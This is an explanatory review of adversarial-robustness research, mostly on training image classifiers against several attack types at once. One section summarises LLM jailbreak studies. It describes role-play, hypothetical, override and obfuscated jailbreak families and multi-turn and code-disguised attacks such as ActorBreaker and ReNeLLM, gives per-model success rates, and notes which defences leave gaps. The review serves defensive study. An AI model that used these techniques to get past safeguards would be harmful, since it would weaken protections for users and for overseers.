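Training on more attacks clearly does help. Wang and colleagues started with a network trained on l-infinity noise and fine-tuned it for ten passes on 21 attack types. These included simulated snow and fog, elastic warping, JPEG compression, and patterns such as polka dots. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

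| Accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.90% | 85.26% |
| Average over three kinds of noise | 31.13% | 52.91% |
| Average over 18 other attacks | 35.88% | 50.67% |

Much of the original network's weakness came from lack of exposure to the attacks during training. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues added the attack types to training a few at a time. Accuracy against some groups, such as the one containing blur and kaleidoscope patterns, clearly improved when training included them. This fits the view that defences mostly cover the attacks their developers included.

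These gains are less reassuring about the worst case. The researchers set the strengths of the 18 other attacks so that the original network would score between 20% and 60% on most of them, which left out the most damaging settings. The results are also averages, so a result of about 50% could include an attack that nearly always works.

### Five kinds of jailbreak

Language models have similarly uneven defences. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried five families of jailbreak on seven open models, with fifty prompts per family:

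- Direct requests had no disguise.
- Role-play prompts told the model to act as a character with no restrictions.
- Hypothetical prompts presented the request as fiction, education or speculation.
- Override prompts claimed to cancel the model's safety instructions.
- Obfuscated prompts hid the request in a cipher, altered spelling or another language.

A language model judged the replies. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained at least some harmful content, even with heavy caveats. The success rates, in per cent, were:

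| Model | Direct | Role-play | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 62 | 94 | 36 | 72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 2 | 82 | 6 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 6 | 66 | 8 | 62 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 14 | 56 | 4 | 56 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0 | 6 | 32 | 0 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 6 | 26 | 0 | 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 64 |

Llama-3.2-3B complied with only 2% of role-play prompts but 82% of hypothetical ones. Phi-4-14B never complied with direct or override prompts but complied with 62% of obfuscated ones. Testing either model only on direct, role-play and override prompts would have made it seem fairly safe.

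The rates probably overstate the danger. The judge rated only 7.1% of replies to obfuscated prompts as fully harmful, and most of the other successes were partial. In a preliminary check, a non-expert human found much lower rates of harm. The judge, Phi-4-14B, was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own replies along with the others.

The ranking of the models is especially uncertain. A second, rule-based judge put the overall success rate on Llama-3.1-8B at 40.8%, compared with 18.4% from the main judge. The rule-based judge searched for standard refusal phrases but matched only straight apostrophes, so it counted refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. The differences between families are harder to dismiss because they are large and appear in every model. Still, a judge that too readily classified fiction as harmful would inflate the success rates for hypothetical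 prompts.

### Larger language models

All seven of those models are small, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and larger models might be safer. Niloy and Rahaman found that attacks tended to succeed less often on the larger of the seven, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and success rate, but seven models are too few to distinguish this from chance.

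In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduce Security Cube, a framework for evaluating jailbreaks, defences and automatic judges on several measures, including success rate, cost and consistency. They ran 13 jailbreak methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that size alone gave no protection. The average success rate was 61.8% on Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, and 61.9% on Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion.

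Four closed models, which outsiders can use only through their developers' services, did much better on average. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because of extensive testing by attackers before release, layered safeguards, and training that teaches models to reason about safety before they answer. But each of the four still had at least one serious weakness, as their success rates under four of the attacks show (in per cent):

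| Model | LLM-Adaptive | GPTFuzzer | ActorBreaker | ReNeLLM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.0 | 9.0 | 53.0 | 68.5 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 1.0 | 35.5 | 79.5 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 64.0 | 25.0 | 27.0 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.0 | 15.5 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.0 | 56.0 | 64.5 | 81.0 | 61.8 |

LLM-Adaptive adjusts a prompt until the model is likely to begin its reply with a word such as "Sure". GPTFuzzer generates many variations of existing jailbreak prompts. ActorBreaker works towards the harmful request over several turns of conversation, and ReNeLLM hides it inside a harmless-looking task such as code completion.

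An attacker who can try all 13 methods will succeed at least as often as the best single one. For o1-mini, that means at least 68.5% of requests, about four times its average of 16.8%. Weaknesses also differed between models. GPTFuzzer almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but was the most successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Xu and colleagues use a concentration index to measure how widely an attack works across models. The index is $\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is model $i$'s share of the sum of the attack's success rates on all the models. With ten models, it is 0.10 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. LLM-Adaptive and ActorBreaker had similar average success rates, about 58% and 61%, but indices of 0.16 and 0.11. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on more than 90% of requests for six models and on at most 5% for the other four, while ActorBreaker succeeded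 on at least 25% for every model.

The four models that stopped LLM-Adaptive are all closed. The attack depends on feedback such as the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, so it may have failed partly because the attacker could see less of that feedback.

ActorBreaker may work so widely because safety training includes few long conversations. Xu and colleagues point out that the training examples are mostly short, single-turn exchanges. The newest models in the comparison came out in 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the systems that have replaced them.

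### Gaps in added defences

Xu and colleagues also added five defences to two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and measured the share of each attack's successes that each defence prevented. The best was Hidden State Guard, which checks the model's internal activations for signs of a jailbreak and blocks the prompt before the model replies. It prevented at least 96% of successes for 11 of the 13 attacks.

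The two exceptions were ActorBreaker and Multijail, which puts harmful requests into other languages. On Mistral-7B, Hidden State Guard blocked only 32% of the ActorBreaker attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which reduced ActorBreaker's success rate from 76% to about 52%. It blocked 20% of the otherwise successful Multijail attacks, while LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens prompts, blocked 87%. Combining the two defences might therefore close the Multijail gap, and Xu and colleagues recommend testing such combinations. ActorBreaker would be harder to stop this way, since none of the five defences blocked more than 65% of its otherwise successful attacks on either model.

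The same defence can also work on one model and fail on another. SelfReminder, which adds safety instructions to the system prompt, prevented 94% of a persuasion attack's successes on Llama-3-8B but only 1% on Mistral-7B. When Niloy and Rahaman had models paraphrase each prompt before answering it, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The increase on Mistral-7B may be noise, because the test used only 20 prompts per model and the flawed rule-based judge, but paraphrasing showed no sign of helping there.

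These were general-purpose attacks. Xu and colleagues say that defences based on internal activations still need testing against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks had defeated many published defences.

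## The view that attack types conflict with one another

One explanation for these gaps is that attack types conflict, so that whatever helps a model resist one exposes it to another. Training on more attacks would then shift the model's weaknesses without removing them. Tramèr and Boneh made an influential case for this view in 2019. They proved that a conflict exists in a small artificial task, then measured its extent in real image classifiers.

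### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task, which they took from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers that depend on its label $y$:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability }p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability }1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

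The strong feature, $x_0$, usually equals the label. Each of the other numbers is a weak feature, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is very slightly on the label's side of zero. The constant $\alpha$ determines how well a classifier can predict the label by adding up the weak features.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, $\alpha$ is 2 and $p_0$ is 95%. Each weak feature has a mean of +0.02 or −0.02, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1, so one alone is nearly useless. But their sum has a mean of 200 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore do well using only the strong feature or only the weak ones.

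These two classifiers have opposite weaknesses. An l-infinity attacker who may change every number by 0.04 can move all the weak features from one class's centre to the other's. The classifier that adds them up drops to 2.3% accuracy, while the one that uses the strong feature stays at 95%. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, which defeats any classifier that relies on it alone. The same attacker could shift the sum of the weak features by only 2.

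Tramèr and Boneh call two attack types mutually exclusive perturbations if no model does better than guessing on average across both. They write this as $R_{\text{avg}}(f;S_1,S_2)\ge 1/|C|$ for every model $f$, where $|C|$ is the number of classes. The formula matches the description only for two classes, where guessing is wrong half the time. With ten classes, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, but $1/|C|$ is only 10%. Their proofs all concern two classes, so the mismatch doesn't affect them.

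### The proof for l-infinity and l1 changes

Theorem 1 covers l-infinity changes of up to $2\eta$ and l1 changes of up to 2. Under these limits, every classifier for the task has an average error of at least 1/2. The proof, in the appendix to Tramèr and Boneh's full paper, uses one simple attack of each type:

1. The l-infinity attacker subtracts $2y\eta$ from every weak feature. Features that centred on $y\eta$ now centre on $-y\eta$, exactly as they would in the other class. The strong feature stays the same.
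2. The l1 attacker subtracts $2x_0$ from the strong feature, which reverses its sign. The weak features stay the same.
3. After the l-infinity attack, an input from class +1 has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. After the l1 attack, an input from class −1 has exactly the same distribution. A classifier that receives such an input has no way to tell which class it came from.
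4. Let $a$ be the chance that the classifier answers +1 on these inputs, and $b$ the chance that it answers +1 on the opposite mixture, with a strong feature typical of −1 and weak features typical of +1. Its accuracy is $\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12(1-b)$ under the l-infinity attack and $\tfrac12 b+\tfrac12(1-a)$ under the l1 attack. These add up to 1.

The two error rates therefore also add up to 1. An attacker who searches for the worst change causes at least as many errors as these fixed attacks, so the worst-case error rates add up to at least 1 and average at least 1/2.

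Neither attack depends on the model, so the bound applies to every classifier, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. The bound cannot be improved, because a classifier that always outputs +1 has an error of exactly 1/2 under both attacks.

The argument extends to any pair of norms $l_p$ and $l_q$ with $1/p+1/q=1$ and $p<2$. It doesn't cover l2, which pairs with itself.

### Rotations and translations

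Theorem 2 gives a similar result for l-infinity noise and small rotations or translations. Tramèr and Boneh imagine the features laid out on a grid, like pixels. The weak features are interchangeable, so all that a rotation or translation achieves is to move the strong feature to one of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. The strong feature now varies a little around +1 or −1, since a value of exactly 1 would stand out wherever it went. Every classifier then satisfies

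$$R_{\text{avg}}(f;S_\infty,S_{\text{RT}})\ge \tfrac12-O(1/\sqrt N),$$

where $S_{\text{RT}}$ contains the rotations and translations, and the last term shrinks as $N$ grows.

A value near +1 isn't unusual among 49 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, so the attacker can hide the strong feature among them. These numbers are also likely to include one near −1, which the attacker can move into the strong feature's usual place. The result looks almost like an input whose strong feature pointed to the wrong class from the start. A rotation can therefore do nearly what the l1 change did in Theorem 1, and the rest of the proof is much the same. The last line of the printed proof has a minus sign where the argument requires a plus, but the theorem is correct as stated. A classifier could ignore all 49 positions, but it would then depend on weak features that l-infinity noise can reverse.

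Tramèr and Boneh also estimated the bound numerically for 49 positions, $\alpha=2$ and at least 200 weak features. One classifier has an error below 10% against the noise and a different one does against the rotations, but no single classifier can get its average error much below 42.5%.

### Why people are a counterexample

In the artificial task, the attacks destroy information by making inputs from the two classes identical in distribution, so nobody could sort them. But a cat in a photograph is still recognisable under faint noise, after a ten-degree rotation, or with a dozen altered pixels. If people can label images correctly under all of these changes, then some classifier can too, and no version of Theorem 1 can hold for those images at those attack strengths.

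Tramèr and Boneh anticipate much of this objection. They caution that such distributions are far simpler than real data and "need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice". They hypothesise that current models learn superficial statistical patterns that share some properties with the features of the artificial task. On this hypothesis, the conflict comes from what networks happen to learn, and a network that recognised objects more as people do might avoid it. The theorem can't show whether existing networks behave this way, so the case for the view depends on experiments.

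### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh tested two ways of extending adversarial training to $n$ attack types. Write $A_k(x)$ for the image that attack $k$ produces from $x$. The "max" strategy trains on whichever attacked image has the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them:

$$L_{\max}=\max_k L(f(A_k(x)),y),\qquad L_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}L(f(A_k(x)),y).$$

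If noise gives a loss of 0.4 on an image and rotation gives 1.6, "max" trains only on the rotated image, while "avg" trains on both with a mean loss of 1.0. "Max" is designed for low union error and "avg" for low average error. Both strategies run every attack on every image, so the computation they need grows in proportion to the number of attack types. Maini and colleagues later proposed multi steepest descent, which chooses between norms at each step of a single attack.

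Tramèr and Boneh first had to improve the l1 attack, because PGD was very slow when it changed only one number per step. Their replacement, SLIDE, changes all the numbers whose gradients are in the top few per cent. With a 1% cut-off, each step changes about 31 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. They varied the cut-off at random during training, because networks trained with a fixed cut-off overfitted and did not become robust in general.

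They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. On MNIST, the limits were 0.3 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1. On CIFAR-10, the limits were 4/255 for l-infinity (half the limit that Mądry and colleagues used) and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for l1. Rotations went up to 30 degrees and translations up to three pixels.

For comparison, they trained a specialist network on each attack type alone. If there were no conflict, and if failures overlapped as much as possible, a single network's union accuracy would equal the lowest accuracy that any specialist achieves on its own attack. The table gives this figure as the ceiling. All figures are union accuracies, in per cent, on 1,000 test images:

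| Data and attack types | Best specialist | Avg | Max | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: l-infinity, l1 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10: l-infinity, rotation | 8.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 71.0 |
| MNIST: l-infinity, rotation | 0.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| MNIST: l-infinity, l1, l2 | 6.8 | 49.9 | 52.4 | 71.8 |

Models trained on several attacks were always more robust to the full set than models trained on one, often by a huge margin, but they never matched specialists on the single attack each specialist was trained against. Tramèr and Boneh put the usual gap at 5 to 10 percentage points of error.

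This conflict is much milder than the one in Theorem 1. In the artificial task, a model's accuracies under the two attacks can't total more than 100%. On CIFAR-10, the "max" network scored 65.7% against l-infinity noise and 62.5% against l1 noise, for a total of 128.2%. Even the l1 specialist, which was never trained on l-infinity noise, scored 53.4% against it. The mild l-infinity limit may have raised these scores, and stronger attacks could reveal a larger conflict.

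### The failure on MNIST

Gradient masking partly explains the 52.4% on MNIST, which is nearly 20 points below the ceiling and looks like the best evidence for a serious conflict. The network trained on l-infinity noise learned first-layer filters that output nothing until a pixel exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are background, with a value of 0, so l-infinity noise of up to 0.3 can't trigger these filters. An l1 or l2 attacker may push a few pixels well past 0.3, but the filters have zero gradient below that threshold, so a gradient-based attack has no information about which pixels to push.

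Gradient-free attacks, which use only the model's decisions, don't have this problem. The network trained on l-infinity noise scored 78.1% against l2 PGD but only 14.0% against a gradient-free l2 attack. The networks trained on all three norms learned the same filters. The "max" network scored 75.7% against l2 PGD, 59.7% against the gradient-free attack, and 56.0% when a success by any of three l2 attacks counted against it.

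Because of the masking, the network trained on l-infinity noise did better against l2 PGD than the l2 specialist, which scored 74.7%. But against all the l2 attacks combined, the l-infinity network scored 11.3% and the specialist 71.8%. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that the specialist had settled in a local optimum. Masking would have given it a lower training loss, but its own solution was far more robust. Training it harder against the same gradient-based attacks could therefore have made it less robust.

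Two other results suggest that the attack types aren't the whole problem. First, the "avg" and "max" networks reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images and fell short only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised images because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks. That would fit the conflict view, but they didn't test this explanation.

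The other result comes from a simple design they describe in a footnote. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A program could check for these pixels and send the image to the rotation specialist if it finds them and to the l-infinity specialist if not. This design's average robust accuracy would be about 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for the "avg" network. The design depends on an artefact of the attack and may not give the best union accuracy. Still, training didn't find this better solution, which they say "might hint at some limitation of adversarial training".

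### Where the conflict lies

*RAMP* (2024) reports that the main trade-off among l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks is between the two strongest. Each attack in effect turns the training images into a different dataset, and the two strongest produce the datasets that differ most from the clean images and from each other. Its proposed remedy includes logit pairing, which trains the network to give similar outputs under these two attacks. If this account is right, a defender has one main conflict to reduce instead of three.

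*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024), which concerns training for provable guarantees, analyses the conflict between two norms through union error. Union error can't be lower than the larger of the two separate errors, and a higher union error indicates a worse trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh's "max" network on CIFAR-10 does well by this measure. Its error is 37.5% under l1 noise and 38.9% under the union of l1 and l-infinity, so l-infinity noise adds very few failures. They observe that most images are robust either to every attack type or to none, and suggest that some images are simply easier. However, overlap between failures doesn't fully measure the conflict, because a network can fail on the same images under both attacks and still do worse on each attack than a network trained only against that one.

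The artificial task also separates the attacks more cleanly than real networks do, because l1 and l-infinity changes act on entirely different features in Theorem 1. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) found that l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations against ResNet-18 fell mostly within a small shared set of 250 directions after l-infinity adversarial training. A defence that made the network less sensitive along those directions might therefore help against all three. But this overlap doesn't guarantee robustness to all three, since Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 model trained only against l-infinity attacks scored just 16.4% against l1 noise.

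A network can also be provably robust under several norms at once. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) introduced MMR-Universal, a training method designed to guarantee this robustness for every l_p norm with p≥1. The guarantees hold only for changes up to a given size, so attack types could still conflict when larger changes are allowed.

### Mixing attack types on one image

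Tramèr and Boneh's affine attack combines two attack types on one image. For some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the attacker may use a fraction $\beta$ of one type's limit and $1-\beta$ of the other's.

Against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of norm-limited noise does no more damage than using the stronger kind alone. Each kind lowers the classifier's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the image, so an attack that uses half of each does the average of their damage, which is never more than the larger of the two. Mixing did only slightly more damage against CIFAR-10 networks. The "max" network scored 61.1% against the union of l1 and l-infinity noise and 58.0% against mixtures.

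Rotation is different because a smaller rotation can be just as harmful as a larger one. If half the rotation budget is enough to move the strong feature to its worst position, the attacker gets the full benefit of rotating and can still use half the noise budget. Mixing noise with rotation reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

Mixing two kinds of noise can also defeat a non-linear classifier that resists each of them separately. In an example from the appendix, Tramèr and Boneh return to the artificial task with $\alpha=2$ and a strong feature that is right 97.7% of the time. They lower the l-infinity limit from $2\eta$ to $1.5\eta$ and raise the l1 limit from 2 to 3. The classifier is

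$$f(x)=\text{sign}\Big(3\,\text{sign}(x_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\tfrac{2}{\sqrt d}\,x_i\Big).$$

The strong feature normally contributes 3 points towards the right label, and the weak features contribute 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The l-infinity attack takes 6 points from the weak features, which leaves $3+4-6=1$. The l1 attack reverses the strong feature, which leaves about $-3+4=1$. The average total still favours the right label in both cases. With 10,000 weak features, the union error is about 33%.

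A mixed attack that uses two-thirds of the l-infinity limit and one-third of the l1 limit can set the strong feature to 0 and centre every weak feature on 0. The input then contains no information about its label, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The example also shows how much Theorem 1 depends on attack strength, since lowering the l-infinity limit by a quarter made robustness to the union possible.

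In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), Rowe, Thérien and colleagues argue that the affine attack is too weak. They say that adding full-strength noise to a fully rotated image makes no visible difference, so the attacker has no reason to divide a budget between noise and rotation. They illustrate this with sample images but don't test it on people. They also prove that, on essentially the same artificial task, no linear classifier gets more than 50% right against an attacker who can use both limits in full, although one can exceed 99% without attacks. They note that deeper networks may do better.

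Their experiments support that qualification. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when an attack changes its output. The results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Attacked images used in training | Accuracy under noise or rotation | Accuracy under both together |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 10.55 | 3.52 |
| Noise or rotation, whichever is worse | 49.86 | 14.25 |
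| Both together | 38.62 | 19.40 |
| Noise, rotation or both, at random | 49.17 | 35.33 |

Training on the union gave little protection against the combination. Adding combined attacks to a random mixture more than doubled accuracy under the combination and lowered accuracy on the union by less than one point. Much of the weakness therefore came from not training on combined attacks. The attack picks the worst rotation and then adds noise, so a more thorough search might lower all the figures in the last column.

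Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combined up to six changes: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and l-infinity noise. Each change acts on the result of the previous one, so the order matters, and their attack searches for the most damaging order and strengths. On CIFAR-10, one of their own defended networks scored 32.3% with a random order and 21.8% with the order the attack found.

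Hsiung and colleagues also found some of the clearest evidence of conflict. Under the five changes other than noise, an undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 44.2%, while a network trained on l-infinity noise scored only 21.3%. Noise training had made the network more vulnerable to colour changes and rotation than an undefended one. After further training on combined attacks, networks of the same design scored about 66%. Training on the combinations from scratch was unstable, so the researchers started from networks that already resisted l-infinity noise.

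The extra training reduced robustness to noise. *CARBEN* (2022), a leaderboard for combined attacks, compares two networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under the five non-noise changes, the network trained on combined attacks scored 36.21%, and the one trained only on l-infinity noise scored 8.95%. Against AutoAttack's noise, the first network scored 20.94% and the second scored 28.94%.

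## The view that the training method is at fault

Tramèr and Boneh's networks fell short of networks trained against a single attack type, but some of their results suggested that training had missed better solutions. In 2020, Maini and colleagues made this their main explanation. They argue that earlier ways of training against several attacks tend to "converge to suboptimal local minima", which leaves a network strong against some attack types and weak against others. They inferred this from accuracy under attack and did not examine the loss surface around their solutions. Their practical claim, that a better training method should raise union accuracy on the same network and attacks, is easier to check.

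### Why separate attacks are short-sighted

The "max" and "avg" strategies run a separate attack for each norm. Maini and colleagues call these attacks "myopic" because each one searches only its own perturbation set. For example, after each step, an l-infinity attack cuts any pixel change that exceeds the limit back to the limit. It can never pass through a perturbation with one large pixel change, even if the loss rises steeply from there and an l1 attacker could use that perturbation.

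This argument depends on the attacks being imperfect. If each attack found the worst perturbation in its own set, the worst of the three would also be the worst in the union, and "max" would solve the inner problem exactly, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge. Their own method searches the same union, so it can improve on "max" as an attack only by finding damaging perturbations that the separate searches miss.

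### Multi steepest descent

Multi steepest descent (MSD) is a single attack that can switch norms at every step. Each norm $p$ has its own limit $\varepsilon_p$ and step size $\alpha_p$. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation, $\delta^{(0)}=0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation, $\delta^{(t)}$.
3. For each norm, take the step $v_p$ that raises the loss fastest, then project the result onto that norm's limit. This gives one candidate per norm.
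4. Compute the loss at each candidate and keep the candidate with the highest loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then train the network on the final perturbation.

In symbols, with $P_p$ for the projection, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_p^{(t+1)},\,y\big).$$

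The projection moves a perturbation to the nearest one within the norm limit. For l-infinity, it works as in ordinary PGD. For l2, it shrinks all the changes by the same factor. For l1, it reduces the size of every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total is within the limit.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with limits of 0.10 for l-infinity, 0.12 for l2 and 0.15 for l1. The step sizes are 0.04, 0.065 and 0.10. The current perturbation is (0.08, 0.04) and the gradient is (5, 12). If the loss keeps rising at these rates for one step, the candidates are:

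| Norm | Step | Before projection | After projection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (0.04, 0.04) | (0.12, 0.08) | (0.10, 0.08) | 0.580 |
| l2 | (0.025, 0.060) | (0.105, 0.100) | (0.087, 0.083) | 0.548 |
| l1 | (0, 0.10) | (0.08, 0.14) | (0.045, 0.105) | 0.605 |

The l1 candidate wins, so the next round starts from (0.045, 0.105). The change to the second pixel is over the l-infinity limit, so a separate l-infinity attack could never have reached this point. Suppose the gradient there is (12, 5). The l-infinity candidate now wins, at (0.085, 0.10), which is too large for the l1 and l2 limits. The attack has reached an l-infinity perturbation through an l1 perturbation. Every candidate fits within at least one norm's limit, so the attack never leaves the union, unlike Tramèr and Boneh's affine attack.

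Maini and colleagues ran 100 rounds on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Like Tramèr and Boneh, they spread each l1 step over several pixel values. They chose the number of values at random between 5 and 20, and found that varying it also reduced gradient masking.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Maini and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tested both on 1,000 images with a broad set of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, restarting most of them ten times. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

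| Data and attack | Limit | Max | Avg | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | – | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.3 | 51.0 | 65.2 | 62.7 |
| MNIST, l2 | 2.0 | 61.9 | 60.1 | 67.9 |
| MNIST, l1 | 10 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 65.0 |
| **MNIST, union** | all three | 42.1 | 34.9 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, none | – | 81.0 | 84.6 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0.03 | 44.9 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.5 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
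| CIFAR-10, l1 | 12 | 39.4 | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| **CIFAR-10, union** | all three | 34.9 | 40.6 | 47.0 |

"Max" beat "avg" by 7.2 points on MNIST but lost to it by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that both strategies are unreliable, because each can converge to a poor balance between attacks, and which one does worse depends on the data.

On CIFAR-10, MSD was slightly behind "avg" on l1 and l2 noise but 5.5 points ahead on l-infinity noise, where "avg" was weakest. MSD also came within 2.7 points of a model trained only on l-infinity noise, which scored 50.7%. On MNIST, the l-infinity model scored 90.3% and MSD scored 62.7%, so better training had closed only part of the gap there.

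The researchers adjusted the older strategies' training settings for this comparison. On MNIST, they trained "avg" with an l1 limit of 12 instead of 10. For "max", they restarted the l1 attack more often and stopped training after the fourth pass through the data, because longer training skewed the network towards l-infinity robustness. On CIFAR-10, they trained both with an l2 limit of 0.3 instead of 0.5. These adjustments show how much hand-tuning the older strategies needed, but don't guarantee that either did as well as it could.

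In a second comparison, MSD had a smaller advantage on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues trained a larger network with Tramèr and Boneh's milder limits for l-infinity and l1 noise. MSD reached a union accuracy of 63.2%, against the 61.1% that Tramèr and Boneh had reported for "max". On MNIST, MSD still had a large lead, at 65.2% to 52.4%. The same MNIST network had scored 58.4% in the main test, and it scored higher here because this test used fewer attacks and no restarts.

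### Sensitivity to settings

The researchers also varied the step sizes used in MNIST training. They tried 24 combinations for each method, using four values for l1, two for l2 and three for l-infinity. They attacked each network with PGD in all three norms and with the pointwise attack, which uses no gradients. "Max" passed 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of the configurations, and "avg" was even more sensitive to step size. MSD passed 50% in about 40% of its configurations.

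Nearly all the networks passed 50% when tested only with gradient-based attacks. The pointwise attack caused most of the failures, so most of the unreliable runs had produced masked gradients. This unreliability is stronger evidence for the view than the best scores alone, because a defender who tried settings at random would usually have got a much weaker network than "max" or "avg" could produce.

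Maini and colleagues link the masking to the thresholding filters that Tramèr and Boneh described, which remove faint pixels. Many first-layer filters in the l-infinity specialist had one large weight and the rest close to zero, while networks trained only on l1 or l2 noise had no such filters. The l-infinity specialist scored 61.8% against l1 PGD but 5.3% against the pointwise attack. The tuned "avg" network scored 66.5% and 45.4% against the same two attacks, and the MSD network scored about 70% against both.

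Changing the relative step sizes could reduce the number of these filters in MSD networks and improve their resistance to gradient-free attacks, but it made almost no difference to "max" and "avg" networks. The link between filters and robustness is only a correlation, and Maini and colleagues caution that the number of filters doesn't consistently predict robustness and that a network with more of them can sometimes be more robust.

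### Later tests of the 2020 networks

Stronger attacks soon lowered these scores. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, found a flaw in the l1 attacks that both earlier groups had used. An l1 attack must stay within the l1 limit and also keep pixel values between 0 and 1. The earlier attacks applied these two restrictions one after the other, which wasted part of the l1 budget.

For example, take two pixels with values (0.9, 0.5), an l1 limit of 0.5 and a proposed change of (+0.6, +0.4). Projecting onto the l1 limit first gives (+0.35, +0.15). But the first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so the final change is (+0.1, +0.15), which uses half the l1 limit. Applying both restrictions together gives (+0.1, +0.4), which uses all of it.

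Croce and Hein's attack, l1-APGD, uses this exact projection. It also adapts how many values it changes at each step, starting with many and changing fewer as the search goes on. Combined with other attacks, it lowered the l1 accuracy of the CIFAR-10 MSD network from the published 53.0% to 46.5%, and that of the "avg" network from 54.0% to 46.8%.

In a second paper, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021), they measured union accuracy again:

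| Network from Maini and colleagues | Published union accuracy | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 47.0% | 41.4% |
| MNIST, MSD | 58.4% | 48.7% |
| MNIST, max | 42.1% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, avg | 34.9% | 21.1% |

Their CIFAR-10 limit for l-infinity noise was slightly larger, at 8/255 (about 0.031), which may explain a little of that drop. On MNIST, where the limits were the same, MSD's lead over both older strategies grew to more than 27 points, which supports the claim that MSD had avoided some of the masking.

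On CIFAR-10, however, MSD's advantage over "max" disappeared when Croce and Hein retrained all three methods. "Max" reached a union accuracy of 44.0%, MSD 43.9% and "avg" 40.1%. Maini and colleagues' "max" network had scored only 34.9% on an easier test, so the fault lay with that training run, not with the strategy of training on the worst of three separate attacks.

This weakens the case for MSD but in one way strengthens the broader view. Two groups used the same strategy on nearly the same network, but something about the training made their results differ by at least nine points. They used different schedules, activation functions and numbers of attack steps.

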